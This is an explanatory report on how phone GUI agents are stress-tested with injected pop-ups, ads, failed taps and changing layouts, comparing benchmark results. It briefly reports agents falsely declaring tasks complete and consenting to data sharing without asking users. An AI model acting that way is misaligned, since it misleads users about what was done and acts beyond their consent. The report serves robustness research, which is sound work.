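# Robustness of GUI agents to pop-up ads, streamed content and changing layouts in mobile apps

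## How does an AI agent read and operate a phone app?

A GUI agent is an AI system that carries out a user's instruction by operating an app's graphical interface, meaning the buttons, menus and text fields a person would use. It receives a picture or a description of the screen and responds with taps, swipes and typed text. *Coati* (Ying, Shi et al., 2026) points out that most phone apps offer no programmable interface through which other software could do the same job. An agent therefore often has no way to operate an app except through the screen.

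Consumer products already work like this. In February 2026, Google's *Let Gemini handle your multi-step daily tasks on Android* announced a beta feature that lets owners of some Pixel and Galaxy phones ask the Gemini assistant to book a ride or reorder a meal on DoorDash. Gemini then runs the delivery app in a virtual window on the phone. Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* lists possible mistakes, including tapping the wrong button and confirming that a task is done when it is not.

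Many agents are trained and tested on static apps. Real apps show ads and permission requests, load parts of a page late, play video and rearrange their buttons. Any of these can make an agent fail a task it would otherwise complete.

### One turn of the loop

*A platform-aware survey of execution, verification, and risk* (Wu and Yang, 2026) breaks GUI agents down into observation, grounding, planning, memory, execution and verification. It treats phones separately from websites and desktop computers because the settings differ in how much an agent can observe, what its actions mean and how much harm a wrong action can do.

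A phone agent works in a loop. *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie et al., 2024) describes an agent called M3A that follows the usual pattern. At the start of each turn, the harness, which is the software that connects the AI model to the phone, takes a screenshot and passes it to the model with the user's instruction and short summaries of the steps so far. The model reasons in text and picks an action from a fixed list: tap, long press, scroll, type, go back, go to the home screen, open an app, wait, give an answer, or declare the task finished. The harness then carries out the action.

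A choice such as "tap Pay" still has to be matched to a particular element or screen position, a step that researchers call grounding. The harness then sends the tap to the phone, usually over the Android Debug Bridge, a developer tool for controlling a phone from a computer. Android needs time to respond, so AndroidWorld includes an optional waiting step that uses rules of thumb to judge whether the screen has stopped changing before the harness captures it again. M3A compares the new screen with the old one, summarizes what the action achieved, and starts the next turn.

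Coati runs on the phone as an app that the user installs, and acts through Android's accessibility service. It checks the result of each action, because a success message from Android means only that the system accepted the tap. The app may have ignored the tap or opened something else.

### Pixels and the accessibility tree

The harness can give the model the screen as pixels, as an accessibility tree, or as both. The pixels are a screenshot, which measures 2,400 by 1,080 in AndroidWorld. The screenshot shows everything a person could see at that moment, including the artwork of a game or the small cross in the corner of an advertisement. But the model has to work out which shapes are buttons and exactly where their edges are.

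The accessibility tree is the operating system's structured list of the elements on screen, with their text, type and position. It exists for screen readers, which read an interface aloud to blind users. The tree gives an agent exact positions and marks which elements it can tap or scroll. However, an icon without text has a name in the tree only if the app's developer wrote one.

Developers often leave out the written descriptions that elements need. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined 49,822 captured screens from AndroidControl, a 2024 collection of recorded phone tasks used to train agents. About 43% of the elements that needed a written description had none. Among input controls such as text fields, checkboxes and switches, the share was 73%, or 69% if the hint text inside an empty field counts as a name. These figures somewhat overstate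 the problem, since some of the images are decoration and need no name. But AndroidControl's apps are probably better maintained than average. In Rico, a broader collection from 2017, 82% of such elements lacked a description.

The tree can have worse faults than missing names. Bishop, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Latent State Estimation Helps UI Agents to Reason*, ran agents that read only text from the tree, and found screens where the tree left out a menu icon. A graph that filled half a page appeared as one blank web element. Buttons behind a dialog box were still listed as though the agent could tap them. In one case, a full-screen advertisement for a plant app covered the display, but the outdated tree contained only the clock and a few notification icons. The agent had no sign that the advertisement was there and no close button to choose.

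Those examples do not show how often a stale tree causes a failure. In *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?*, Favreau, Lo and colleagues (2026) sorted 105 failed runs of a simple agent on AndroidWorld by cause. They attributed two to an outdated tree and 31 to errors in reading the screen or hitting the target. But AndroidWorld's apps are quiet, so the count may be of little use for judging apps full of advertisements. The problem also occurs outside Android. *Tactile* (2026), which describes an agent system developed mainly for Apple's desktop computers, lists missing, incorrect, stale and noisy accessibility data among its limitations.

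Early comparisons of the tree and screenshots gave mixed results. With OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo as its model, M3A solved 30.6% of AndroidWorld's tasks from the tree alone and 25.4% when it also had screenshots. On a second set of small web tasks, it solved 59.7% from the tree alone and 67.7% with screenshots. Rawles and colleagues suggested that screenshots helped there because the tree was often incomplete on those pages, but both results were reversed with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which casts some doubt on that explanation. These models are now old, and newer designs tend to combine the inputs. Coati uses the tree when it holds enough labelled, visible elements, and has a model read the screenshot for games, custom-drawn screens and embedded web pages where the tree is of no use.

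### Coordinates and element numbers

An agent also has to specify where on the screen to act. It can give pixel coordinates, or the harness can number the entries in the tree, often drawing the numbers onto the screenshot, so that the model can reply with "tap element 14". AndroidWorld accepts both.

An agent that taps by screen coordinates does not need the tree. If it recognises the cross on an advertisement, it can tap the cross even if the tree contains no such element. This method is less precise, because the model must estimate the position from the picture, and a small error can make the agent tap the neighbouring button.

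Choosing elements by number lets the agent target them exactly, but it depends on the tree. If the tree is missing, the agent has no numbers to choose from. If the tree leaves out an element, the agent cannot select it. An element without a name still has a number, but the model has to guess its function from the picture or its surroundings. If the tree is out of date, an agent that chooses number 14 will act on the place where that element used to be.

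Choosing an element by number instead of by coordinates does not by itself prevent a misplaced tap when the page moves. In AndroidWorld a tap is a touch at a screen position, so the harness must first convert the number into coordinates. Those coordinates can be out of date by the time of the tap, as can coordinates chosen from a screenshot. Element numbers offer protection only if the harness reads the screen again just before tapping and finds the same element in its new place.

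### Repeating last week's order

Suppose a user asks an agent to repeat last week's order in a food delivery app. The agent opens the app, receives the home page and taps "Orders". On the next turn, it finds last week's noodles in the list and taps "Reorder" beside them. When the basket appears, the agent checks the dishes and the address, then taps "Place order". Google's product hands control back to the user at this step. A confirmation page appears and the agent reports that it has finished.

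This short run depends on three assumptions: the screen shows everything that matters, it doesn't change before the tap lands, and the tap has the intended effect. All three hold in an app without pop-ups, streamed content or changing layouts.

If the list of orders loads slowly, the app might show yesterday's pizza from the phone's storage while it is still fetching older orders from the server. If the harness takes its screenshot at that moment (a premature observation), the agent sees only one past order and may repeat the wrong meal.

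A playing video also changes between screenshots, and waiting does not solve the problem. Suppose a clip on the restaurant's page shows a two-second caption saying that the noodles now contain peanuts. If the agent takes one screenshot before the caption and the next one after it, it misses the warning. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving GUI Agents in High-Dynamic Environments*, built desktop tasks to test agents on such gaps. In one task, an error message that calls for a page refresh appears between two screenshots, and an ordinary agent misses it and keeps clicking the login button. A phone agent that takes one screenshot per action can miss changes in the same way.

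A button can move after the agent takes a screenshot but before it taps. For example, the agent may choose where to tap from a screenshot in which "Reorder" sits halfway down the page. Before the tap arrives, a promotional banner loads at the top and pushes the list down, so the tap lands on the "Reorder" button of a different meal. This is a stale action, meaning one that was correct for the screenshot but is wrong for the current screen.

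With a pop-up, the tap can hit the right button at the right time and still go astray. The agent taps "Reorder", and instead of the basket the app opens a full-screen offer of a free trial membership with a large "Continue" button. An agent that takes this for the checkout may sign the user up. Here the tap did not have the intended effect. (Had the offer appeared while the agent was still reasoning, it would have covered the button and caught the tap, which is the moved-button problem again.)

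In a sample of 40 tasks, Bishop and colleagues found that the action an agent ordered matched the action that took place in about 85% of steps. Even when the app does nothing unexpected, an agent can tap the wrong element or type the wrong text in the right field. When the ordered and actual actions differed, the language model worked out what had happened 61% of the time.

### States, actions and transitions

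Researchers often describe this kind of task as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of making decisions one step at a time. The model consists of states (the condition of the phone and its apps), actions (taps, swipes, typing) and transitions (the rules for which state follows an action taken in a given state). A reward marks the goal, such as placing the right order. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

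In a partially observable process, the agent receives only an observation of the state. The delivery app's state includes the orders that have not loaded yet and the basket stored on the server. The screenshot shows part of this state, and the agent must infer the rest from what it has seen and done.

Making that inference explicit can help. Bishop and colleagues had a language model write down, at each step, which action had actually taken place, what the current screen was, how much progress it had made, what had gone wrong and whether the task was complete. Over 135 tasks, the success rate with the simplest prompting method rose from 28.1% to 45.9%. A stronger method gained less, from 35.6% to 43.7%, a difference that could be due to chance.

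An agent can check its guess about a hidden basket by opening it, but it may have no way to recover a caption that appeared and disappeared between screenshots. For this reason, Liu and colleagues object in their desktop study to earlier robustness tests that use visible pop-ups, because those tests still treat the screenshot after each action as a complete record of the state.

The same model gives a way to sort disturbances. Liu, Da and colleagues (2026), in *AndroidReality*, placed a layer of software between the phone and the agent that can interfere at three points in each step:

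$$s_{t+1} \sim \tilde{T}(s_t,\ \phi^A(a_t)), \qquad \tilde{o}_{t+1} = \phi^S(s_{t+1})$$

Here $s_t$ is the current state and $a_t$ is the action the agent chose. The function $\phi^A$ interferes with the action before it reaches the phone, and can drop the tap, delay it or freeze the app. The altered transition rule $\tilde{T}$ takes the app to an unexpected screen, such as an advertisement, a consent sheet or a rating prompt. The function $\phi^S$ changes how the resulting state appears to the agent, through larger text, a dark theme, a rotated screen or a half-loaded page, without affecting progress on the task. These disturbances lowered the success rates of the eight agents in the study by 13 to 36 percentage points.

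In the delivery app, the half-loaded list of orders changes the state shown, the membership offer changes the transition, and a tap on "Reorder" that never registers changes the action executed. The button that moves while the agent is reasoning is harder to classify, because in a basic Markov decision process nothing happens until the agent acts, whereas a phone's screen can change at any time. AndroidReality's delayed taps cover part of this problem, but failures that depend on timing mostly need separate tests.

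### AndroidWorld, the clean benchmark

AndroidReality and several other robustness tests take their tasks from the AndroidWorld benchmark. AndroidWorld has 116 tasks in 20 apps, such as creating a calendar event or sending a text message, and runs them in an emulator, a program that imitates a phone. When the agent stops, another program checks the result, mostly by inspecting the phone's data. For a calendar task, it checks whether an event with the right title, date and length now exists. Names, dates and other task details vary at random from run to run.

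Nearly everything else stays fixed. Each task starts on an emulated Pixel 6 with Android 13, the same app versions and the clock set to 15 October 2023. Rawles and colleagues chose apps that need no login and keep their data on the device, so every run could start from the same point. A typical food delivery app meets neither condition. The benchmark also doesn't systematically vary the interface theme or the data already in an app, according to *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026). This makes it a good baseline, because a tester can add one disturbance and leave the rest alone. Small differences in scores still need careful interpretation, because M3A scored 27.6%, 26.3% and 33.2% on three random draws of the task details.

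Some agents now solve all or nearly all of the benchmark's tasks. When Rawles and colleagues released it, the best agent they tested solved 30.6% of the tasks, against 80% for people. Favreau and colleagues record that the public leaderboard listed five systems at 100% by 9 November 2026, and their own system averaged 98.0% on fresh versions of the tasks. Scores depend on the set-up. The agent FinalRun has a published score of 97.4%, but it solved 71.6% of the tasks when rerun for *AndroidFlux* (2026), and about 59% when Ying and colleagues ran it with Gemini 3.8 Flash as its model.

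High AndroidWorld scores also carry over poorly to some other tests. The agent in *HyMobileAgent* (2026) completed 82.6% of AndroidWorld's tasks but 42.0% of those in a benchmark on physical phones, and a rival agent fell from 77.6% to 9.7%. The second benchmark uses Chinese apps and different tasks, so it is unclear how much of the drop is due to pop-ups, slow loading or moving buttons. Measuring the effect of each would require running the same task with and without it.

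## How far does performance fall when tests inject pop-ups, layout changes and failed taps?

Several research groups have tested agents by running a task on an undisturbed phone (a clean run), then repeating it with a disturbance inserted on purpose (a perturbation). In the three main phone tests, every agent's overall success rate fell, by about 4 to 33 percentage points. This range leaves out one doubtful figure, which this section examines below.

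The usual measure is the robustness drop. In AndroidReality, the benchmark whose three points of interference appeared in the previous section, Liu and colleagues define it for each category of disturbance $c$:

$$\Delta_c = SR(\mathcal{M}_0) - SR(\widetilde{\mathcal{M}}_c)$$

Here $SR$ is the success rate, $\mathcal{M}_0$ is the clean phone and $\widetilde{\mathcal{M}}_c$ is the phone with disturbances of that category. An agent that solves 60% of tasks on clean runs and 45% with pop-ups has a robustness drop of 15 points. A second formula gives the extra steps the agent takes, which in simpler notation are

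$$E_c = n_c - n_0$$

where $n_c$ is the average number of steps in a run with disturbances of category $c$ and $n_0$ is the average on clean runs.

The drop in success rate and the change in step count can both mislead. An agent that solves few tasks on clean runs can lose only a few percentage points. An agent that wrongly declares success halfway through a task takes fewer steps than one that finishes it. When AndroidReality interfered with GUI-Owl-1.5-8B's actions, the model's success rate on the affected tasks fell from 50.0% to 30.4%, but its runs became about half a step shorter.

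### AndroidReality's 24 disturbances

AndroidReality can produce 24 kinds of disturbance. Eight change how the screen looks, six interfere with actions and ten put something unexpected in the agent's way. They also include a rescaled display, a different date format, an app that hangs until the agent restarts it, a sudden return to the home screen, message notifications and update prompts.

Liu and colleagues assigned one disturbance to each of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks and gave every agent the same pairings. Changes to the display lasted for the whole run, while pop-ups appeared at a chosen step. Some settings were mild, such as an 8% chance that any given tap would be dropped. Agents could take up to 20 times as many steps as a person needs, so closing a pop-up would not make them run out of steps. Each agent attempted each pairing once.

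The eight agents in the test used open models, which anyone can download, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training ("7B" in a model's name means 7 billion). Liu and colleagues report drops of 13 to 36 points. They tested the six GUI-Owl models with and without disturbances in the same set-up, and those models' scores fell by 13.4 to 24.6 points. GUI-Owl-7B fell from 63.8% to 48.3%. GUI-Owl-1.5-32B had the best score of the six without disturbances, 67.7%, and fell to 43.1%. Larger models were not better protected, since both 32B models lost more points than GUI-Owl-7B.

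The 36-point drop is for ByteDance's UI-TARS-1.5-7B and is probably much too high. For the two UI-TARS models, Liu and colleagues took the clean scores from the original UI-TARS paper and the disturbed scores from their own runs. The measured drop therefore includes the effect of any differences between the two set-ups, such as different prompts or step limits.

The clean score of 64.2% may belong to a different model, and it matches the AndroidWorld score that ByteDance published for UI-TARS-1.5. ByteDance Seed (2025) announced UI-TARS-1.5 in April 2025. ByteDance's *UI TARS* documentation distinguishes the released 7B model from a "top-performing" UI-TARS-1.5, which researchers had to request.

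Results from another benchmark, AnTrap, suggest that the true drop for UI-TARS-1.5-7B could be a small fraction of 36 points. The model solved only 29.7% of AnTrap's undisturbed tasks, even with three tries at each, and its score with disturbances in AndroidReality works out at about 27.6%. However, the two benchmarks use different tasks, so subtracting one score from the other would repeat the original mistake.

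The other ByteDance model, UI-TARS-7B-SFT, scores 33.0% without disturbances (a figure taken from another source) and about 26% with them. This 7-point drop is outside the range that Liu and colleagues give for all eight agents.

### Do failed taps do the least harm?

Liu and colleagues conclude that interference with actions causes the smallest drops in most agents. They attribute this to the agents' habit of retrying when a tap changes nothing on the screen. However, their scores do not support the claim about most agents, because another category caused a smaller drop in four of the eight models (GUI-Owl-1.5-4B, GUI-Owl-1.5-8B and both UI-TARS models).

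GUI-Owl-1.5-8B lost 19.6 points to interference with actions, 13.6 to changes to the display and 26.1 to unexpected screens. GUI-Owl-1.5-4B lost 12.5 points to interference with actions, 25.0 to changes to the display and only 2.3 to unexpected screens. The 2.3-point drop is small partly because the model solved just 31.8% of those tasks on clean runs. The UI-TARS results are weaker evidence because the borrowed clean scores cover the whole benchmark, and the tasks in one category may be easier or harder than average.

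The effect of a failed action also depends on how it fails. GUI-Owl-1.5-32B handled short delays and dropped taps fairly well but did worse when an app hung or took a long time to load. The 8B model also had trouble with dropped taps. When the screen froze after an action, the average success rate of the six GUI-Owl models fell from 69.4% to 47.2%.

Two other disturbances had larger effects. A more compact display cut the average from 59.4% to 12.5%, and a message notification cut it from 73.3% to 13.3%, but each average rests on only five to eight tasks per model. Liu and colleagues also singled out these types because all six models did worse on them, which favours large drops. In their breakdown for GUI-Owl-1.5-32B, they counted missing or skipped disturbed runs as failures, so problems with the test itself could add to the apparent loss. On the few tasks with a dark theme, GUI-Owl-1.5-8B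 did better than on the clean runs.

### Four common mistakes

Liu and colleagues read through the agents' failed runs, including the screenshots, actions and models' written reasoning. Four mistakes accounted for most of the failures that the disturbances caused.

One error was to keep tapping a button's old coordinates after the display had rotated or changed size. The agent would hit empty space or a neighbouring element, then tap the same point again, in extreme cases dozens of times, without locating the button in the new screenshot.

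Agents also failed to notice when an action had gone wrong. In one run with smaller text, GUI-Owl-7B had to save a contact's phone number, but it entered the number in the "Company" field and saved the contact without checking. When the test dropped a tap, some agents went on to the next step as though the tap had worked, and reported success even though the page had never changed.

A third mistake was to treat the distraction as part of the task. GUI-Owl-7B was asked to delete three recipes from a cooking app, but a false security warning appeared. It pressed "Continue" instead of "Cancel", then read the risk summary and ticked every box on three pages of a fake security check. It ran out of steps before opening the cooking app.

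Finally, some agents closed the distraction correctly but then lost track of the goal. One agent, told to turn the screen brightness to maximum, had already opened the quick settings panel when a message notification appeared. It dismissed the notification, ended up on the home screen and declared the task complete. A test that only checked whether the agent had closed the notification would have counted this as a success.

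These mistakes became the basis for a recovery module, which a later section describes.

### AnTrap's ten traps

In *Are Android GUI Agents Robust Against Runtime Anomalies?*, Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built the AnTrap benchmark around a wider range of problems. They first had three agents attempt 600 everyday tasks in more than 30 apps on physical phones, and sorted what went wrong into ten categories. For the benchmark, they combined the 116 AndroidWorld tasks by Rawles and colleagues with 120 new ones in the same families of apps. They tested 16 models on all 236 tasks, with and without each kind of trap.

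| Where the trap acts | Name | What the test does |
|---|---|---|
| Screen | External interruption | Shows a permission request, dialog, notification banner or full-screen advertisement |
| Screen | Visual obscuration | Blurs or covers part of the screenshot |
| Reasoning | Temporal conflict | Shows the model an outdated or unrelated screenshot |
| Reasoning | Visual hallucination | Alters labels in the screenshot, for example from "Save" to "Delete" |
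| Action | Grounding error | Shifts a tap by 20 to 50 pixels in each direction |
| Action | Type mismatch | Turns a tap into a long press or double tap, or reverses a swipe |
| Action | Intent deviation | Taps a different button or types the wrong text |
| Several steps | State deadlock | Ignores the agent's commands for a period |
| Several steps | Context disruption | Opens the home screen or the list of recent apps |
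| Several steps | Loop | Presses "back" to undo the agent's progress |

Several of these traps imitate the agent's own mistakes rather than problems with an app. External interruption is the closest to an ordinary pop-up, but it does not measure the effect of advertisements separately. Of the 92 prepared messages, eight are full-screen advertisements and the rest are permission requests, dialogs and banners. Unlike AndroidReality, AnTrap does not test rotated screens or larger text.

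Each trapped run contains one trap, which appears at a random moment in the first 80% of the normal step allowance. Gan and colleagues extend the allowance by 15% to give the agent time to recover. Annotators checked that the tasks remained possible and that the traps could plausibly occur on a real phone, and the researchers revised those that failed.

The table below gives success rates in percent for four of the 16 models and for people.

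| | Clean | Average over traps | External interruption |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.2 | 66.5 | 64.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.9 | 63.6 | 61.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.3 | 56.6 | 55.1 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 63.1 | 47.7 | 43.2 |
| People | 94.1 | 93.4 | 94.1 |

People lost nothing to pop-ups. Five annotators and two of the researchers took this part of the test after some training, without hints about which trap to expect. Their average covers the six traps that make sense for a person, since the test cannot slip a false screenshot into someone's reasoning. (GPT-5.4's average leaves out the shifted taps, because it chose elements by number.)

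Across the 16 models, external interruptions lowered scores by an average of about 11 points from the clean score, and the average drop over all traps was 7 or 8 points. Scores were often lowest on traps that lasted several steps. For example, GUI-Owl-7B fell from 63.1% to 26.3% when the phone suddenly left the app. Claude Sonnet 4.6's largest drop was 12.3 points, on the loop trap.

The scores probably understate how often a single attempt fails, because Gan and colleagues count a task as solved if any of three tries succeeds. Suppose a disturbance reduces an agent's chance of success on each try from 80% to 60%. If the tries are independent, its chance of at least one success falls only from 99% to 94%. For a user whose agent has already bought the wrong item, a correct third attempt would not make up for the mistake.

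Small differences in the table also mean little. Nine of the trapped scores, across six models, are higher than the same model's clean score, by up to 2.1 points. For example, the plain version of GUI-Owl-1.5-8B solved 64.8% of tasks on clean runs and 66.9% with part of the screen hidden. Hiding part of the screen is unlikely to help, so the gain is probably noise, though the longer step allowance may also have contributed.

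### Does more reasoning help?

AnTrap includes four models in both a "thinking" version, which writes out its reasoning at length before acting, and a plain version. The thinking versions all scored higher on clean runs, but the traps lowered their scores by about as many points as they did for the plain versions. Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 62.7% to 56.6% with thinking and from 52.1% to 46.3% without it, drops of 6.1 and 5.8 points. GUI-Owl-1.5-32B lost 7.1 points with thinking and 5.8 without. In the other two pairs, the drops differed by 0.1 points.

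Some models differed more than the averages suggest. With external interruptions alone, the thinking version of Qwen3-VL-8B lost 3.4 points and the plain version lost 14.0. The thinking model lost less to these interruptions in three of the four pairs. But in the loop trap, the thinking version of Qwen3-VL-8B lost 25.8 points and the plain version lost 4.2. It seems that longer reasoning can help an agent deal with a visible pop-up but can be useless or even harmful when the app keeps undoing the agent's progress. Four pairs of models are too few to establish a general pattern.

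### One model, two very different drops

Some models were tested in both AndroidReality and AnTrap, and their results don't always match. GUI-Owl-7B lost nearly the same amount in each, 15.5 points in AndroidReality and 15.4 in AnTrap. But GUI-Owl-1.5-32B lost 24.6 points in AndroidReality and only 5.8 or 7.1 in AnTrap, depending on the version.

Differences in test design could explain much of this. AnTrap inserts one event into each run and gives the agent three tries. AndroidReality gives it one try, and in 44 of the 116 tasks it changes the display, usually for the whole run. An agent can close a pop-up and carry on as before, but if it can't find buttons on a rotated screen, every later step is harder. A model that is good at dismissing interruptions could therefore do well in AnTrap and badly in AndroidReality.

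The comparison also gives conflicting evidence on whether newer models are more robust. In AnTrap, GUI-Owl-1.5-8B lost only about 4 percentage points, far fewer than its predecessor, the 7B GUI-Owl. In AndroidReality, it lost 19.8 points, more than the older model. The size of an agent's drop therefore depends heavily on the disturbances, their length and the number of tries.

### Interruptions with consequences

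AndroidReality and AnTrap both use AndroidWorld's relatively quiet apps. *D-GARA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 152 tasks written for eight popular commercial apps. Five are Chinese: JD.com (shopping), Weibo (social network), Bilibili (video), Amap (maps) and Ctrip (travel). The others are Amazon, Facebook and Google Maps.

Their harness reads the app's list of on-screen elements and inserts an interruption when it finds certain words. In a map app, for example, it may wait until at least three of the labels "Drive", "Nearby", "Metro" and "Mine" appear. If the agent accepts a request for location access, the phone opens the settings page, and if it refuses, the app closes. Either way, the agent then has to return to the task.

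About 71% of the interruptions concern the network, the battery or overheating, which Chen and colleagues consider the most common problems in daily use. Update prompts and feedback forms make up about 10%, and app crashes and permission requests about 9% each. There is no separate category for advertisements.

All five models did worse with interruptions. The table shows how many of the 152 tasks each model solved. The last two columns are calculated from the published percentages. "Lost" tasks are those a model solved only on the clean run, and "gained" tasks are those it solved only with the interruption.

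| Model | Clean | Interrupted | Drop (points) | Lost | Gained |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 122 | 104 | 11.8 | 32 | 14 |
| GPT-4o | 105 | 92 | 8.6 | 35 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 105 | 70 | 23.0 | 49 | 14 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-72B | 77 | 60 | 11.2 | 40 | 23 |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 91 | 41 | 32.9 | 55 | 5 |

A low-battery warning does not make it easier to search for a hotel, so most of the gained tasks must come from ordinary variation between runs. That variation must also account for some of the lost tasks.

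This affects a second measure that Chen and colleagues propose, the robust success rate, which is the share of tasks solved on the clean run that the agent also solves when interrupted. GPT-4o scores 66.7%, but interruptions may not explain all of the failures, because an erratic agent would score below 100% even without them. To separate the effect of interruptions from ordinary variation between runs, one would also need to know how many tasks the agent solves on both of two clean runs.

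A model's input can also change how robust it appears. When Chen and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash only screenshots, without exact element positions, its clean score fell from 80.3% to 45.3%, and its drop under disruptions shrank from 11.8 points to 4.0. The screenshot-only agent scored lower in both conditions and had less room to fall, so its smaller drop is not good evidence of greater robustness.

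Many pop-ups in D-GARA offer an easy option, such as "Close" beside "Install Now", and the agents usually chose it. Chen and colleagues then removed that option, so that the agent had to install the update and return to its task. On tasks that each agent could do without interruptions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B succeeded 96.2% of the time with two buttons and 41.3% with one, while AgentCPM-GUI-8B fell from 82.4% to 9.3%. A test whose pop-ups all have a clear "Close" button may therefore be a poor measure of how agents handle compulsory steps.

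A crash can cause an error even after the agent seems to have recovered. In one run, GPT-4o detected that an app had crashed, reopened it and returned to the search page. It had typed a search term there earlier, and its action history still included that step. But the search box now contained the app's own suggestion, and GPT-4o pressed the search button without retyping the term.

### Recorded screenshots give a different kind of result

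Researchers can also show an agent recorded screenshots and ask what it would do, which is simpler than running live apps. *GUI-Robust* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,318 such tasks from websites and Windows programs, but none from phones. In 200 of the tasks, something goes wrong: an advertisement or cookie notice covers the page, a login page or CAPTCHA appears, the page loads slowly, the connection fails, or a click has no effect.

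UI-TARS-1.5-7B completed 21.6% of a sample of ordinary tasks and 4.7% of the abnormal ones. CogAgent-9B, another model trained for operating interfaces, completed 14.4% and 2.1%. The ordinary and abnormal tasks are different, so these gaps are not robustness drops in the sense used above. The abnormal tasks also call for two additional responses, waiting and asking a person for help.

Judging by its step-by-step scores, UI-TARS seems to have had more trouble choosing an action than finding the right place on the screen. Its accuracy in locating elements was 62.3% on ordinary tasks and 61.8% on abnormal ones, while its accuracy in choosing the action fell from 35.4% to 28.9%. An agent had to match the recorded action and position at every step to complete a task, so even a small loss of accuracy can make many tasks fail.

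This method can't show whether an agent recovers from a mistake because, as Chen and colleagues point out, the next recorded screenshot appears whatever the agent does. An agent that clicks on an advertisement never has to deal with the page that would have opened. Agents also get no credit for reaching the goal by another route, so the live tests are better evidence of how an agent would behave on a phone.

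### Results for newer models

Developers have replaced many of the models in these tests. D-GARA tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are several generations old. AnTrap tested more recent proprietary models, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer ones since. OpenAI's successors to GPT-5.4 include GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

*RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two phone agents, Mobile-Agent-E and AppAgent, on 35 tasks, and five other agents on 172 web tasks. All used GPT-5.5 except one web agent, which used Claude Opus 4.8. For the phone tests, the researchers rewrote apps to add seven disturbances: overlays, promotional pop-ups, incoming calls, notification banners, changed font sizes, rotated screens and on-screen keyboard problems.

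All seven agents that Wu and colleagues tested solved fewer tasks with the disturbances, with relative losses from 13.8% to 78.6%. Relative loss is the drop in score divided by the score without disturbances, so a fall from 50% to 25% is a relative loss of 50%. By the same measure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost about 10% in AnTrap and GUI-Owl-1.5-32B about 36% in AndroidReality. Wu and colleagues' range covers web and phone agents together, so it is not an estimate for phones alone. Like AnTrap, their test counted a task as solved if the agent succeeded once in three tries. It also limited each run to ten steps, which leaves few steps to recover from an interruption.

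The result shows that a newer model alone is not enough to make an agent robust. But Mobile-Agent-E was designed in 2025 and AppAgent in 2023, so an agent built for GPT-5.5 might do better. Wu and colleagues also found that the agents behaved less safely overall when disturbed. When an agent succeeded both with and without a disturbance, it often took a considerably different route in each run. Two undisturbed runs can also differ, so the disturbance may not have caused all of that difference.

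In *How GUI Agents Fail*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on 169 tasks in ten apps on physical Android phones. They mapped each app's pages and used video of the screen to see where an agent left a workable path or got stuck in a loop. They did not insert any disturbances, so their results do not show how much disturbances reduce performance.

Of the successful runs, 51.2% contained a detour or a loop. GPT-5.6 Sol completed the most tasks but had the lowest recovery score, which combines how often and how quickly an agent gets back on course. The score only counts occasions when the agent had already gone off course. If GPT-5.6 Sol goes off course mainly in difficult situations, its low score may partly reflect that difficulty.

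## Why do pop-ups and advertisements mislead agents?

A full-screen advertisement gives an agent a second task besides the user's. The agent has to recognise that the advertisement is not part of the user's task, find out how to close it, close it without accepting anything, and resume the original task where it stopped. Agents can fail at any of these four steps, and a mistake at one often makes the next harder.

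### Getting past an advertisement

Advertisements are hard to recognise partly because of their timing. The screen normally changes after each tap, so an agent can easily mistake an advertisement that appears at that moment for the next page of its task.

The design of pop-ups also confuses agents. *Understanding the Sneaky Patterns of Pop-up Windows in the Mobile Ecosystem* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated program that ran for an hour in each of 100 popular Android apps, half from a Chinese app store and half from Google Play in the US. It found 1,374 pop-ups in the Chinese apps and 277 in the US ones. The researchers labelled a pop-up as misleading if it had confusing wording or buttons, offered no way out, preselected a privacy-related option, or appeared out of context. By that standard, 95% of the promotional pop-ups in the Chinese apps and 90% of those in the US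 apps were misleading. The standard is broad, because a pop-up counts as out of context if it is unrelated to the button the program has just pressed, which would be true of many honest advertisements.

Once an agent recognizes an advertisement, it still has to find the close button, which may be a tiny cross in a corner. RealGUINoise, by Wu and colleagues, measured how much such buttons change an agent's route on websites. It counted the steps that an agent changed, added or left out compared with its undisturbed run, and divided by the length of that run. When the agent completed the task both with and without the disturbance, this ratio averaged 0.81 over all disturbances and 1.60 for small close buttons, the highest of any kind.

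The cross may also be fake. *MadDroid* (2020) describes an advertisement in a racing game whose cross was part of the picture, so tapping it opened the advertiser's page. An agent that has learned to close windows by tapping the cross will tap this one too. The back button is not always safe either. In one PDF reader that Wu, Wang and colleagues examined, pressing it to leave the app brought up another advertisement.

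In *SMAN-Bench*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found video advertisements that users cannot close in the first seconds, so the agent has to wait before closing them. Other advertisements disappear when a countdown ends. If the agent has already decided to tap the close button, its tap may land on whatever is underneath. A tap that misses the close button, or hits a "Skip" button that is really a link, can open a store page in another app.

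An agent can also close a pop-up by accepting its offer. Wu, Wang and colleagues show a dialog in which an "Install" button for an advertised app closely resembles "Cancel", and another that offers a small cash reward and has only a "Next" button. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) describes an agent that consented, without asking its user, to the user's data being shared for personalised advertising. The agent could then continue its task, so a test that checked only the final result would have missed the mistake.

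RealGUINoise checked for unsafe actions on its phone tasks. Neither agent took any in undisturbed runs, but with disturbances, the share of safe runs fell to 80.0% for Mobile-Agent-E and 54.3% for AppAgent. The share of tasks solved also fell, from 40.0% for both agents to 25.7% for Mobile-Agent-E and 8.6% for AppAgent.

The last step is to return to the task, which is harder if the agent has followed an advertisement into another app. Xu and colleagues report that agents stuck on an unrelated page have trouble deciding what to do next.

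### When closing the pop-up is the mistake

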